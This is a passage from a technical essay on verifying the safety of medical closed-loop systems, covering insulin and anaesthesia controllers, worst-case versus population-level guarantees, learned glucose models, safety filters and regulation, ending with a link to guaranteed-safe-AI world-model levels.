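A virtual cohort's agreement with population data can be misleading. If developers chose the cohort to match one population's statistics, a later match with a similar population is weak evidence that the model is accurate, and errors in two parts of the model can cancel out. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore recommend checking the parts first. For a pacemaker lead, developers would compare the lead model with bench tests, the heart model with scans from before the operation, and the combined model with scans from afterwards. They would then compare the cohort with population data, preferably using full distributions and not just averages.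 Any model that converts a computed quantity, such as stress on a lead, into a clinical outcome needs its own check, and suitable data for that are scarce.

Their workflow covers models built from physical or physiological equations, but not patient models inferred from data by machine learning, for which no common standard exists yet.

### Replacing animal tests

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing requirements for some drugs, starting with monoclonal antibodies, and named computer models among the replacements. Computer models were already more established in heart safety testing. An October 2025 study, *Quantitative assessment of the usability of electromechanical human-based modelling and simulation*, reports that the FDA and its European counterpart endorse simulation for assessing the risk of arrhythmia before human trials, but that its use in regulatory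 decisions remains limited.

Simulation also depends on laboratory work. These heart models take as input a drug's measured effect on each ion channel, usually from tests on cells, as the April 2026 review *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* explains. If a drug also acts through a channel that nobody tested, the simulation will leave out that effect in every virtual cell in the population.

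## 2012 onward: Guarantees for every patient or for most patients

One dangerous response in one virtual cell is enough to flag a drug. A claim that a treatment loop is safe has to cover people whom nobody has simulated. Let p stand for the numbers that distinguish one patient from another, such as insulin sensitivity. Researchers state the claim in two ways:

for every p in P, the loop is safe for p

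for p drawn at random from D, Pr(the loop is safe for p) ≥ 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − δ

The first is a worst-case bound. P is a set of parameter values, usually a range for each parameter, and a single unsafe p makes the claim false, however rare that patient is. The second is a population-level guarantee. D is a distribution of patients, ε is the largest share for whom the loop may fail, and δ is the probability that the guarantee is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. Researchers need to know how far patients can differ, but not how often they do, to prove a worst-case bound, while a population-level guarantee requires them to sample patients as often as they actually occur.

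### One night of insulin

Reachability analysis is a common way to prove a worst-case claim. The software computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after a few minutes, then repeats the step from that set. If none of these sets includes a dangerous level, no run of the model can reach one.

*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) applied this to a simple overnight controller. Every five minutes the controller reads the glucose sensor and picks one of five insulin rates, from zero at low glucose to the highest rate above 300 mg/dl. The patient is simulated with the Dalla Man meal model, simplified to at most nine changing quantities. Dinner contains 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate, glucose starts between 120 and 160 mg/dl, and each sensor reading may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dl in either direction. The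 controller makes 144 decisions over a 720-minute night.

These decisions make the computation hard. Suppose the set contains glucose levels from 112 to 126 and the controller raises its rate at 120. Because of sensor error, a true level of 112 can read as 122 and a true level of 126 as 116, so the software has to follow the whole set at both rates. Two branches at each of 144 decisions would produce about 10⁴³ sets. Chen and colleagues therefore merge the sets for each moment into one box that encloses them all. Each analysis then takes four to five minutes, but the box also contains states that no run can reach, so the result can be too pessimistic.

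| Requirement | Lower insulin rates | Higher insulin rates |
|---|---|---|
| Never below 70 | Proved | Proved |
| Never above 300 | Not proved, though no simulation went above 300 | Proved |
| Between 70 and 180 for the last two hours | Not met | Not met |

The proofs cover a range of dinners, starting levels and sensor errors, but they use only one published set of physiological parameters, so they do not cover differences between patients. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier proof by a University of Pennsylvania group for a controller used during surgery. That proof covered ranges of patient parameters but left out meals and sensor noise.

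They also replaced the equations for digestion with a fitted curve and did not add the fitting error to the model, because the original equations themselves approximate laboratory data. They call this error tiny, but by their own figures it can reach about 0.03 per gram of carbohydrate, and the fitted curve peaks at about 0.10. Leaving the error out is acceptable for a benchmark, which is how they describe their controller, but a proof about a product would have to allow for it.

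### Safe anaesthesia for a set of patients

Propofol keeps patients unconscious during surgery but also lowers their blood pressure. A group at the University of British Columbia has built a safety layer for controllers that set the propofol dose automatically. In *Benchmark Problem*, Gan, Dumont and Mitchell (2015) explain that a patient can be within every limit now and still be certain to leave them, because the drug already in the body keeps acting after the pump stops. The layer therefore has to compute the set of safe states, called the viability kernel, from which at least one permitted infusion keeps the patient within the limits until the end of the operation.

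Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2017), in *A Formally-Verified Safety System for Closed-Loop Anesthesia*, proved that their safety system keeps drug concentrations high enough to work but low enough to avoid an overdose. The proof covers all permitted infusion rates and states, whereas simulations can only try some of them. But anaesthetists cannot measure these concentrations during an operation, so the guarantee applies to concentrations that the system calculates from a model of the average patient.

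The layer works as a backup controller. Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues describe it in *Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control*. An ordinary controller sets the dose while the patient is well inside the kernel. Near the edge, the layer mixes in its own safe dose, and at the edge it takes over. The ordinary controller can be arbitrarily complicated because the proof depends only on the kernel and the takeover.

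If the patient could be any one of several models, the layer uses only the states that lie in all of their kernels. The group proved that, for models of a form that suits anaesthesia, a single infusion then keeps every model safe. The drawback is that the most sensitive patient sets the limit for everybody. Suppose blood pressure must not drop by more than 50%. After the pump stops, one patient's pressure drops by a further 8 percentage points and another's by 20. The first patient could receive propofol until the drop reaches 42%, but a layer that must be safe for both has to stop the pump at 30%.

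Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*, measured this price in simulation. They used models of nine patients at high enough risk to need continuous blood pressure monitoring through an artery, and they limited the drop to 50%:

| What the safety layer knows | Patients who became sufficiently unconscious |
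|---|---|
| The patient's exact model | All |
| That the patient is one of the nine | Fewer than half |
| The same, plus blood pressure readings | All |

In the last row, the layer predicts the blood pressure under each model and discards any model whose predicted drop differs from the measured one by more than 17 percentage points. The group calls this falsification, a term that for insulin controllers means an optimiser-guided search for failures. Readings from the first few minutes ruled out the extreme models. If the sensor fails, the layer discards no models, so missing data cannot make it less cautious.

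This result is encouraging but easier to get than it looks, because every simulated patient was one of the nine models. The 17% threshold is also the largest error seen in the ten patients from whom the models came. If a new patient's blood pressure holds steady for several minutes and then collapses, the layer might discard the cautious models in those first minutes, when it needs them. Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails if the patient matches none of the models in the set. They also assume that the layer can calculate each patient's propofol concentration, although published propofol models can differ fourfold right after an injection.

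The two goals conflict even when the layer has an exact model of the patient. With the limit at 30% or 40%, some patients still did not become sufficiently unconscious. Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2019) found in *A formalized safety system for closed-loop anesthesia* that limits on blood pressure lengthen the time to unconsciousness, especially in sensitive patients, who may need a second drug to support their blood pressure. Hosseinzadeh, van Heusden and colleagues compared three ways of enforcing such limits and warn that differences between published results may come from the patient models rather than the methods.

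### When no dose suits everybody

With insulin, a wide range of patients can leave no safe dose at all. Suppose that dinner will take glucose to 270 mg/dl without insulin, that it has to end up between 70 and 180, and that each unit of insulin lowers it by 10·s, where s is the patient's insulin sensitivity. The dose d must satisfy this for every s in the range:

70 ≤ 270 − 10·s·d ≤ 180

The dose d must be at least 9/s units for the least sensitive patient and at most 20/s for the most sensitive, where s is each patient's sensitivity coefficient. Mangharam and Pappas use coefficients between 3 and 10 as an example. With those values, d must be at least 3 and at most 2, so no single dose works for every patient. If the designer gives up the upper glucose limit and requires only that nobody falls below 70, a dose of 2 units is allowed, but it leaves the least sensitive patient at 210.

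Mangharam and Pappas suggest splitting patients into three groups and verifying the controller for each:

| Group | Sensitivity s | Safe doses in this example, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 3–10 | None |
| Insulin-resistant | 3–5 | 3.0–4.0 |
| Average | 5–8 | 1.8–2.5 |
| Insulin-sensitive | 8–10 | 1.13–2.0 |

Someone then has to determine which group a new patient belongs to, and a mistake is dangerous. The 3 units of insulin that suit a resistant patient would lower the most sensitive patient's glucose by 300 mg/dL. The usual way to learn how a system behaves is to give it extreme inputs, which Mangharam and Pappas compare to turning a car aggressively, but doctors cannot do that to a patient. Gan and colleagues doubt that hospitals will soon allow even a short test phase during anaesthesia.

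A controller can learn a patient's sensitivity from doses that are safe for everybody. Suppose it starts with 1.5 units, which takes the most sensitive patient down to 120. If glucose then falls by 75, and the measurement may be wrong by 20 in either direction, s lies between about 3.7 and 6.3. That range overlaps two groups, but it is narrow enough to have safe doses, from 2.5 to 3.1 units. The patient has high glucose for one evening as a result. Sensitivity can also be quite different the next morning, so the range has to widen again as the measurement ages.

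### The Glycemic Safety Tube

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, prove a worst-case bound for a whole range of patients. Their insulin controller keeps glucose between 70 and 180 at all times, even if the wearer never announces a meal. The proof uses a version of the minimal model with three equations, for glucose, the delayed effect of insulin, and insulin in the blood. It assumes that:

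- four patient parameters lie within known ranges;
- glucose from meals enters the blood no faster than a known limit, D_max;
- the controller's estimates of glucose and of the two insulin quantities, which no sensor measures, are wrong by no more than known amounts;
- the controller's settings satisfy a list of inequalities that depend on these limits.

The controller asks for no insulin effect while glucose is at or below 125, the middle of the range, and for more as glucose approaches 180. It then works backwards to the insulin level that would produce this effect, and to the pump rate that would produce that level. The proof considers the first moment at which glucose could leave the range and shows that glucose must be moving back inside at that moment. This requires one inequality at each edge:

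at 180: (a − r)·180 > D_max

at 70: S_G·(G_b − 70) > 70·r

Here a is the strongest insulin effect the controller can request, and r is the largest possible difference between the requested effect and the real one. S_G is the rate at which glucose returns to normal by itself, and G_b is the patient's normal level. The first inequality means insulin must be able to outpace the largest meal. The second means that once the controller stops requesting insulin, the leftover effect must be weak enough for glucose to recover by itself.

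Singh and colleagues use an average S_G of 0.028 per minute and a normal level of 80, so r must stay below 0.004. If a patient's normal level is 72, the limit is 0.0008, and if it is 70, no controller can satisfy the inequality. Part of r is estimation error, which adjusting the controller cannot remove. So if P includes patients with a low enough normal level, the proof is impossible.

The limits on estimation error are the weakest of the assumptions. They are set at three standard deviations of a Kalman filter's error. Singh and colleagues treat them as hard limits, but a normally distributed error exceeds three standard deviations about 0.27% of the time. With a reading every five minutes and independent errors, that would happen about five times a week. The filter also calculates its error for a patient with average parameters.

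The group simulated 100 virtual patients for three days in each of three scenarios. The first varied S_G and two insulin parameters by 30% either way and the normal levels of glucose and insulin by 10%. The second varied the timing and size of meals, and the third varied all of these. Glucose stayed within the range in every simulation. The group then tried the controller on six virtual patients in simglucose, the free version of the UVA/Padova simulator, which has 13 equations. With three meals a day, glucose was above 180 on average 6.6% of the time. All six patients went above 180 at some point, but none fell below 70.

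This is good control by clinical standards, which usually aim for at least 70% of the time in range. But the property the theorem guarantees failed in all six patients. The theorem assumes that insulin from the pump enters the blood at once, whereas real pumps deliver it under the skin, where absorption takes time. Singh and colleagues leave this delay and the sensor's lag to future work, and call a proof for the larger model an open problem.

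### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking runs random simulations instead of examining every state. It checks each simulation against the specification and uses statistics to bound the probability of a failure. The Oxford group did this with its heart model. The number of runs needed depends only on ε and δ, not on the complexity of the patient model, so the method works on simulators far too large for reachability analysis.

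The 3/N rule for simulated nights without a violation approximates an exact formula. If the true failure rate is ε, the probability that n random patients are all safe is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result:

ε = 1 − δ^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05:

| Random patients, all safe | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
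| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

A controller that is safe for all 30 virtual patients in the commercial UVA/Padova simulator could still be unsafe for almost one patient in ten. Simulating the same 30 patients for more days does not lower this limit, because it adds no new patients.

All of these limits apply to real patients only if D, the distribution from which the software draws its virtual patients, describes them, and running more simulations cannot test whether it does. In *A one-size-fits-all artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes* (2022), one insulin algorithm treated a million virtual people for 52 weeks each. Every one of them spent less than 1% of the time with glucose below 54 mg/dl, a seriously low level. But the researchers had replaced any virtual person who had a time constant more than ten times larger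 or smaller than the mean. Some of the people they replaced could not exist, but others might represent the patients for whom the algorithm works badly.

*High-performance Uncertainty Quantification in Large-scale Virtual Clinical Trials of Closed-loop Diabetes Treatment* (2022) describes a stricter filter, which keeps only patients whose normally distributed parameters all lie within one standard deviation of the mean. About 68% of people would pass for a single parameter. If the parameters varied independently, about 15% would pass for five parameters and 2% for ten. Drawing more virtual patients does not add any from outside this range.

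Results also depend on the choice of patient model. *Large-scale Virtual Clinical Trials of Closed-loop Treatments* (2022) reports tests of the same algorithm on a million virtual people in each of two patient models. The algorithm did better in the second model, although the researchers had chosen its settings using the first. They suggest that this is because the people in the second model differ less from one another.

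Rare failures take many simulation runs to find, and rare-event simulation reduces that number. One version makes dangerous days more common in the simulation and then corrects for it. If a type of day occurs 100 times as often in the simulation as in reality, each failure on such a day counts as one hundredth of a failure. *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses rare-event methods to estimate how often a device fails a particular patient, based on models of that person's body and eating habits. The aim is to measure risk in systems that patients have modified themselves, whose users report good results but whose rare failures nobody has counted.

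*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) describes a way to make such statements about a region of inputs, such as a range of meal times and sizes. The method fits a fast approximation to the simulator and measures the approximation's error on further simulations. In simglucose, it classified every point in one region of meals as safe, with 95% confidence. That result, too, is for the simulated patient the researchers selected.

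### Monitors that do not need to know the patient

Some questions about a patient have answers that do not depend on the unknown parameters. For example, if one person's glucose readings are 100, 104 and 112 and another's are 150, 160 and 180, the second rise is twice the first in both cases. An alarm that uses only this ratio treats both people alike, regardless of their starting levels or how strongly they react.

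A group at the University of Pennsylvania has developed this idea into parameter-invariant monitors. These monitors remove from the data everything that a change in the unknown parameters could explain, and test what is left. In theory, this makes the false alarm rate the same for every patient. *Parameter-Invariant Monitor Design for Cyber Physical Systems* (Weimer, Ivanov and colleagues, 2018) uses such a monitor to detect meals. Wearers sometimes forget to announce a meal, and the pump then gives too little insulin. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) also addresses this problem.

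The researchers tuned four meal detectors to raise about two false alarms a day on the same clinical data. Their new detector found 86.9% of meals, and the others found 79.4%, 74.1% and 73.4%. Differences between patients matter more for safety than these overall rates. For every patient, the new detector found at least 55% of the reported meals and raised no more than 3.7 false alarms a day. The worst results of the other three were considerably worse. Two false alarms a day would be tolerable for a phone reminder, but not for a pump that gives a full meal dose of insulin each time.

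The monitor still needs equations of the right form, even though it does not need the parameter values. *Parameter-Invariant Design of Medical Alarms* (Weimer, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) addresses this with two tests, one that assumes the event has happened and one that assumes it has not. If the data contradict both assumptions, the monitor warns that its model is inaccurate, and if they contradict neither, it reports the result as undecided. The paper demonstrates the design on an alarm for infants having lung surgery, whose breathing tube can slip and ventilate only one lung. Blood oxygen falls only after a delay, so the alarm uses breathing rate, exhaled carbon dioxide and the volume of each breath. The Glycemic Safety Tube and the anaesthesia layer have no such warning for a patient outside P, although the anaesthesia layer could raise one if the readings contradicted all of its models.

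A monitor also needs a safe action to switch to. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) describes monitors with thresholds learned for each patient, tested with OpenAPS and with a simpler insulin rule. They predicted hazards better than monitors based on medical guidelines or machine learning, but in simulation the system prevented only 54% of them, probably because stopping an insulin pump takes effect too late. Stopping propofol is itself dangerous because the patient can wake during surgery, so Gan and colleagues propose limits that include a minimum concentration.

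### Who bears the remaining failures

The argument for worst-case bounds is strongest when failures depend on a patient's body. Suppose 100,000 people use an insulin controller and 0.01% of patient-days, or ten a day, end in dangerously low blood sugar. This could happen to different people each day, or to the same ten people every day because the controller does not suit their bodies. A bound on patient-days does not distinguish the two cases, but the second is much worse, because those ten people get all of the harm and none of the benefit. They are also likely to be people whom the data covered poorly.

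A population-level guarantee can also hide a high failure rate in one group. If very insulin-sensitive people make up 5% of users and the controller fails 20% of them, those failures add only 1 percentage point to the overall failure rate. A designer can avoid this by testing each group separately, which requires about 300 patients per group with no failures to support a 1% limit. This helps only for groups identified beforehand.

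The anaesthesia simulations, however, show that a worst-case bound can also harm patients. The layer that was safe for all nine models left most of the patients insufficiently anaesthetised. In an operating theatre, an anaesthetist would step in, and the patient would again depend on human judgement. A worst-case bound also covers only the patients in P, so a patient just outside P has no guarantee. I would not treat "for every patient" as the stronger claim without first seeing how the designer chose P.

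Regulators already rely mostly on population-level evidence, because clinical trials provide it. A trial of 150 people without a serious event leaves a failure rate of up to 2% possible. When the FDA accepted virtual patients for testing insulin controllers, it did not let them replace trials in people. The agency's 2023 recommendations on patient models include explaining the assumptions and checking predictions against independent data. They apply equally to a proof that covers every patient in P and to a test on patients sampled from D.

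The British Columbia group wrote its proofs with regulatory approval in mind. In the 2018 thesis *Safety-preserving control of systems with multiplicative model uncertainty*, Yousefi hopes they will make it easier to get closed-loop anaesthesia approved. A regulator who received such a proof would still have to ask why nine or ten patients were taken to represent everyone who might need an operation.

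## 2017 onward: Insulin controllers that learn

The insulin proofs and searches described so far relied on equations for the patient and on controllers whose rules an engineer could read. Kumar, for example, found that a controller resumed insulin during low glucose, traced the fault to one filter and proposed a change. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. No single weight has a medical meaning, so an engineer has no readable rule to correct.

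A neural network can predict glucose while an ordinary program chooses the dose, or it can choose the dose itself. If the simulated patient is also a network, one misleading pattern in the records can affect both the controller and its test.

### Glucose models learned from patients

Detailed physiological models are hard to fit to one person because doctors cannot measure many of their quantities without tracer studies. In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* (2018), Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan of the University of Colorado instead trained small networks on glucose and insulin records. The records covered 17 people for 40 nights each and came from a home trial of a pump that shut off when it predicted low glucose. Each network takes three hours of readings and doses and predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. Networks that predicted only five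 minutes ahead were accurate but useless, because they repeated the current reading.

To allow for error, the group trained one network for the average prediction, one for a high estimate and one for a low estimate. For a high estimate F at the 95% level, training minimises this penalty, where G is the actual reading:

0.95·(G − F) if G is above F

0.05·(F − G) if G is below F

A reading above the estimate is penalized 19 times as heavily as one equally far below it, so F settles at a level that glucose exceeds about 5% of the time.

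The controller then looks for an insulin plan that brings the average prediction close to 140 mg/dl and keeps the high and low estimates within limits. The pump delivers the first dose of the plan, and the controller computes a new plan at the next reading. This general method is called model-predictive control. If no plan meets every limit, the controller drops the upper limit first. As a last resort, it returns to the patient's background rate or stops the pump.

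With six virtual adults from the Dalla Man model, glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dl for 93% of the time and fell too low in about 2% of runs. With patients simulated from the clinical data, the figures were 69% and about 3%. But each patient in this second group was simulated by a network trained on the same nights as the controller's own network. In those records the pump had stopped whenever glucose seemed about to fall, so a network could wrongly learn that withholding insulin lowers glucose. If both networks learned this, the controller would do well in the test but badly in a person. Dutta and colleagues accept that using the same data may make their results look better, but add that an inaccurate simulated patient could also make the controller look worse.

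### Checking that insulin lowers glucose

Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, looked for this kind of error. Conformance here means that a learned model obeys a known fact of physiology. For the same glucose history G, more insulin must never raise the prediction F:

I ≤ I′ ⇒ F(G, I) ≥ F(G, I′)

Researchers gave two copies of a network the same inputs, except that one insulin dose was up to 0.1 units larger in the second copy. A solver then computed an upper bound on how far the second copy's glucose prediction could exceed the first's. If the bound is zero or less, the network obeys the rule that extra insulin must not raise predicted glucose, for every input in the stated range (glucose from 40 to 400 mg/dl and a dose of up to 5 units).

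The training data came from the observation period of a clinical trial, with about 38 days per person. The paper gives the number of people as both 24 and 29. Each network predicts glucose an hour ahead from the last 30 minutes:

| Model | Typical error, mg/dl | Predictions within 20% | Can more insulin raise the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 46 | 63% | Yes |
| Separate first layers for glucose and insulin | 47 | 62% | Yes, by about 25 mg/dl for 0.1 units |
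| The same, with constrained weights | 46 | 61% | No, proved |
| Forecast of no change | 56 | 58% | Not applicable |

Both unconstrained networks failed. In one example, a patient's recorded glucose fell from 81 to 43 in half an hour, and the second network predicted that it would be 181 an hour later. With 0.1 units more insulin, the network predicted 208. A controller that relied on this network could give insulin to a patient whose glucose was already dangerously low.

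Kushner and colleagues report the size of the worst failures but not the share of inputs that cause failures. The worst cases hardly changed when they restricted the glucose inputs to the 10,800 histories in their data, so impossible glucose curves do not explain them. The failures were smaller when glucose was high. People with high glucose often take insulin without eating, so their records show glucose falling after a dose instead of rising as it usually does after a meal. The researchers had removed periods with a meal between the inputs and the prediction, but earlier or unrecorded meals could still have distorted the networks' predictions.

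The third network cannot fail this check. Insulin enters it through weights that are zero or negative, and all later weights on the path are zero or positive, so extra insulin can only lower the output or leave it unchanged. These constraints barely reduced accuracy. However, a network that ignores insulin would also pass, as would one that learns only half of insulin's true effect. A controller using a network that learned half the effect would give about twice the dose needed. Preventing this would require setting a minimum effect per unit of insulin, which differs between patients.

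*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses verified properties of a neural network that predicts glucose as evidence in an assurance case. The network was trained on the 30 virtual patients in simglucose and has only two layers of eight neurons, because larger networks are harder to verify. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. This can reveal that a model wrongly predicts that insulin raises glucose, but cannot prove that a model never does.

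These checks cover the network but not the patient it helps treat. Sirman et al. (2026) explain in *Vancomycert*, a case study of automated drug dosing, that network verifiers accept only properties written as linear constraints on inputs and outputs. Such constraints can't capture nonlinear drug equations, treatment without a fixed end or differences between patients, so the study used an interactive theorem prover for these.

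### A network that copies a tested controller

Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to imitate their model-predictive controller. The university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes a trial in which 15 adults with type 1 diabetes stayed at a hotel and used each controller for 20 hours. Glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. The network needed about a sixth of the computation, which matters for a small pump.

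ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas* lists the trial as open-label, so participants knew which version they were using. The result supports the claim that the copy controls glucose about as well as the original over a day. It provides little evidence about rare harm, because even if none of 15 people has a serious event, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

A later Virginia system, AIDANET, is designed to work without meal announcements. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, its network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. Six adults used it at home for a week and their usual commercial systems for another week. Without meal announcements, glucose was in range 67.7% of the time and below 70 mg/dl 1.6% of the time.

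The developers also compared the network's doses with the original algorithm's on recorded data, and 99% differed by less than 0.032 units. For someone whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dl per unit, a difference of 0.032 units changes glucose by about 1 mg/dl, and twelve in a row in the same direction would change it by about 15. If the pump receives a command every five minutes, the remaining 1% amounts to about three larger differences a day. The comparison found no larger differences when glucose was below 70 mg/dl, but it covers only situations that occur in the recordings.

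Larger trials have followed. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Fully Closed Loop at Home* lists 36 participants in a randomised crossover trial of AIDANET. Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues (2026) have since published the trial in *Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System*. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AIDANET At Home Study* compares use with and without meal announcements.

Networks can also take over one part of the controller's work. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a network that detects meals and recommends a dose. It detected 83.3% of meals, on average 26 minutes after they began. Of its detections, 16.6% were false, and each of these could trigger insulin when the patient had not eaten.

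### Learned dosing with a safety filter

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to raise the score. It cannot experiment freely on patients, so it usually learns in a simulator. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms that penalise unsafe results during training. They trained each program on one virtual patient per group and tested it on nine others. Seven of the eight lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on the new patients. The eighth kept time in range under 40% for both the training and the test patients. Training on a single patient makes such a drop likely, but the results show that a program that meets a safety limit in training may not meet it for the next patient.

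Their remedy is a filter, which they call a shield. A second network forecasts up to two hours of glucose for each action under consideration, and the filter penalises actions whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dl. If the forecast is too high by at most ε, and the filter's threshold is 70 + ε, then for any action that passes:

true glucose ≥ forecast − ε ≥ 70

If the forecast meets this error limit with probability 1 − α, the guarantee holds with the same probability. The proof requires a limit on the forecaster's error for this patient, but no equations for the body. The forecaster's average error was about 3 mg/dl in the simulator that also supplied its training data. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts. Later readings can reveal a bad forecast only for the dose the patient received, not for the doses the filter rejected.

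The working filter is also less strict than the one in the theorem. It makes risky actions less likely without forbidding them, and it switches off the forecast check when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dl, to avoid overreacting to noise. In type 1 diabetes, it raised time in range by an average of 6 percentage points. A simpler filter with fixed rules often made glucose control worse, because large corrections caused lows, the lows triggered carbohydrate intake, and glucose rose again.

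Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, also check doses against a learned forecast. They use the forecaster's past errors to set a safety margin, a technique called conformal calibration. If a dose fails the check, the software searches for the largest reduced dose that passes.

Their forecast covers only 30 minutes. According to a 2019 review by Kushner and colleagues, insulin under the skin peaks after about 75 minutes and stays active for three to five hours, so most of a dose's effect comes after the period the filter checks. The filter also does not intervene when glucose is high and rising, which is when a controller is likely to give large doses.

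In the UVA/Padova simulator, glucose was in range 83.75% of the time on average, although the paper's abstract gives 87.9%. It was below 70 mg/dl 8.8% of the time, or about two hours a day, against 22% and 23% with the two automatic controllers in the comparison. The usual clinical target is under 4%.

### What regulators ask

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices asks manufacturers to plan for failures, including a fallback mode for when the loop cannot continue safely. It also recommends comparing a patient model with data not used to build it. For a learned model, that comparison has to include the effect of changing the dose. The two faulty Colorado networks predicted glucose on test data as well as the sound one did, so all three would have passed a check of accuracy alone.

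Software that learns also changes after approval. Manufacturers normally need a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the agency authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. Such a plan is well suited to retraining a meal detector to meet a stated accuracy, but a controller that keeps adapting to one wearer is harder to cover because nobody can run a new trial for each person.

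*A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) describes one way to test an update. It compares versions of a dosing algorithm in two programming languages by replaying 24 hours of real patient data and estimating how glucose would have differed with the new doses. The estimate assumes that insulin acts linearly, so it is useful for small differences in dose. According to the paper, the method does not simulate catastrophic failures, where the body's own response to severe low glucose would matter.

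### Systems on the market and their evidence

*Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, lists commercial systems including Tandem's Control-IQ, Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, Insulet's Omnipod 5, the iLet, CamAPS FX and Diabeloop. The Virginia networks are not among them. Several of the commercial systems adapt to the wearer, for example by updating an estimate of daily insulin needs, but only within rules that engineers wrote.

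After tests in simulation, randomised trials supplied the main evidence of benefit. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested Control-IQ. The 2025 review covers a trial in young children, and *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a larger one in adults:

| System | Participants | Length | Time in range |
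|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | 168 people with type 1 diabetes | 6 months | Rose from 61% to 71%; stayed at 59% in the control group |
| CamAPS FX | 74 children aged 1 to 7 | Two periods of 16 weeks | 72%, against 63% with a sensor and an ordinary pump |
| Control-IQ+ | 319 people with type 2 diabetes | 13 weeks | Rose from 48% to 64% |

*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, cites a combined analysis of 65 trials with 3,623 participants, in which automated insulin delivery increased the time glucose stayed in the target range by 11.7 percentage points, or almost three hours a day.

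### Proof, simulation, trials and monitoring

The methods used to verify infusion pumps can also verify the ordinary code around a neural network, such as a program that refuses any dose above a limit regardless of the network's output. Whether the limit is safe still depends on the patient. If at most 3 units of insulin are active and each lowers glucose by 40 mg/dl, glucose can drop by 120 mg/dl, which is tolerable from 200 but dangerous from 150.

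Evidence about the network's own choices comes mainly from simulation and, for a copy such as Virginia's, also from comparison with the original. Trials then show whether people benefit on average and reveal common harms. In the six-month Control-IQ trial, none of the 112 people using the system had an episode of severe low blood sugar, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%.

Finding rarer harms depends on monitoring after sale. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one user in 10,000 has a given serious event in six months would take about 30,000 users with no cases over that period. Updating the controller weakens that evidence, because those users wore the old version.

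## 2024 onward: What the medical cases imply for verified AI systems

A learned insulin controller raises the question of what anyone can prove about an AI system that acts on something nobody fully understands. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, because tests can miss failures that the testers did not think of. They call their approach guaranteed safe AI.

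In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework for AI safety with three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system, or each output before it takes effect, against the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The pacemaker researchers used the same parts and called them a heart model, a requirement and a model checker. The 2024 proposal is much more ambitious, and its examples include a diagnosis agent whose world model represents the human body.

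### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column gives a rough counterpart from the medical work:

| Level | World model | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain the assumptions | A dosing network without a check on its outputs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Glucose networks trained on patients' records |
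| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | None |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The UVA/Padova simulator, which experts wrote themselves |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | None |
| 5 | No model; the specification must hold in every possible world | The random heart, for the two pacing limits |

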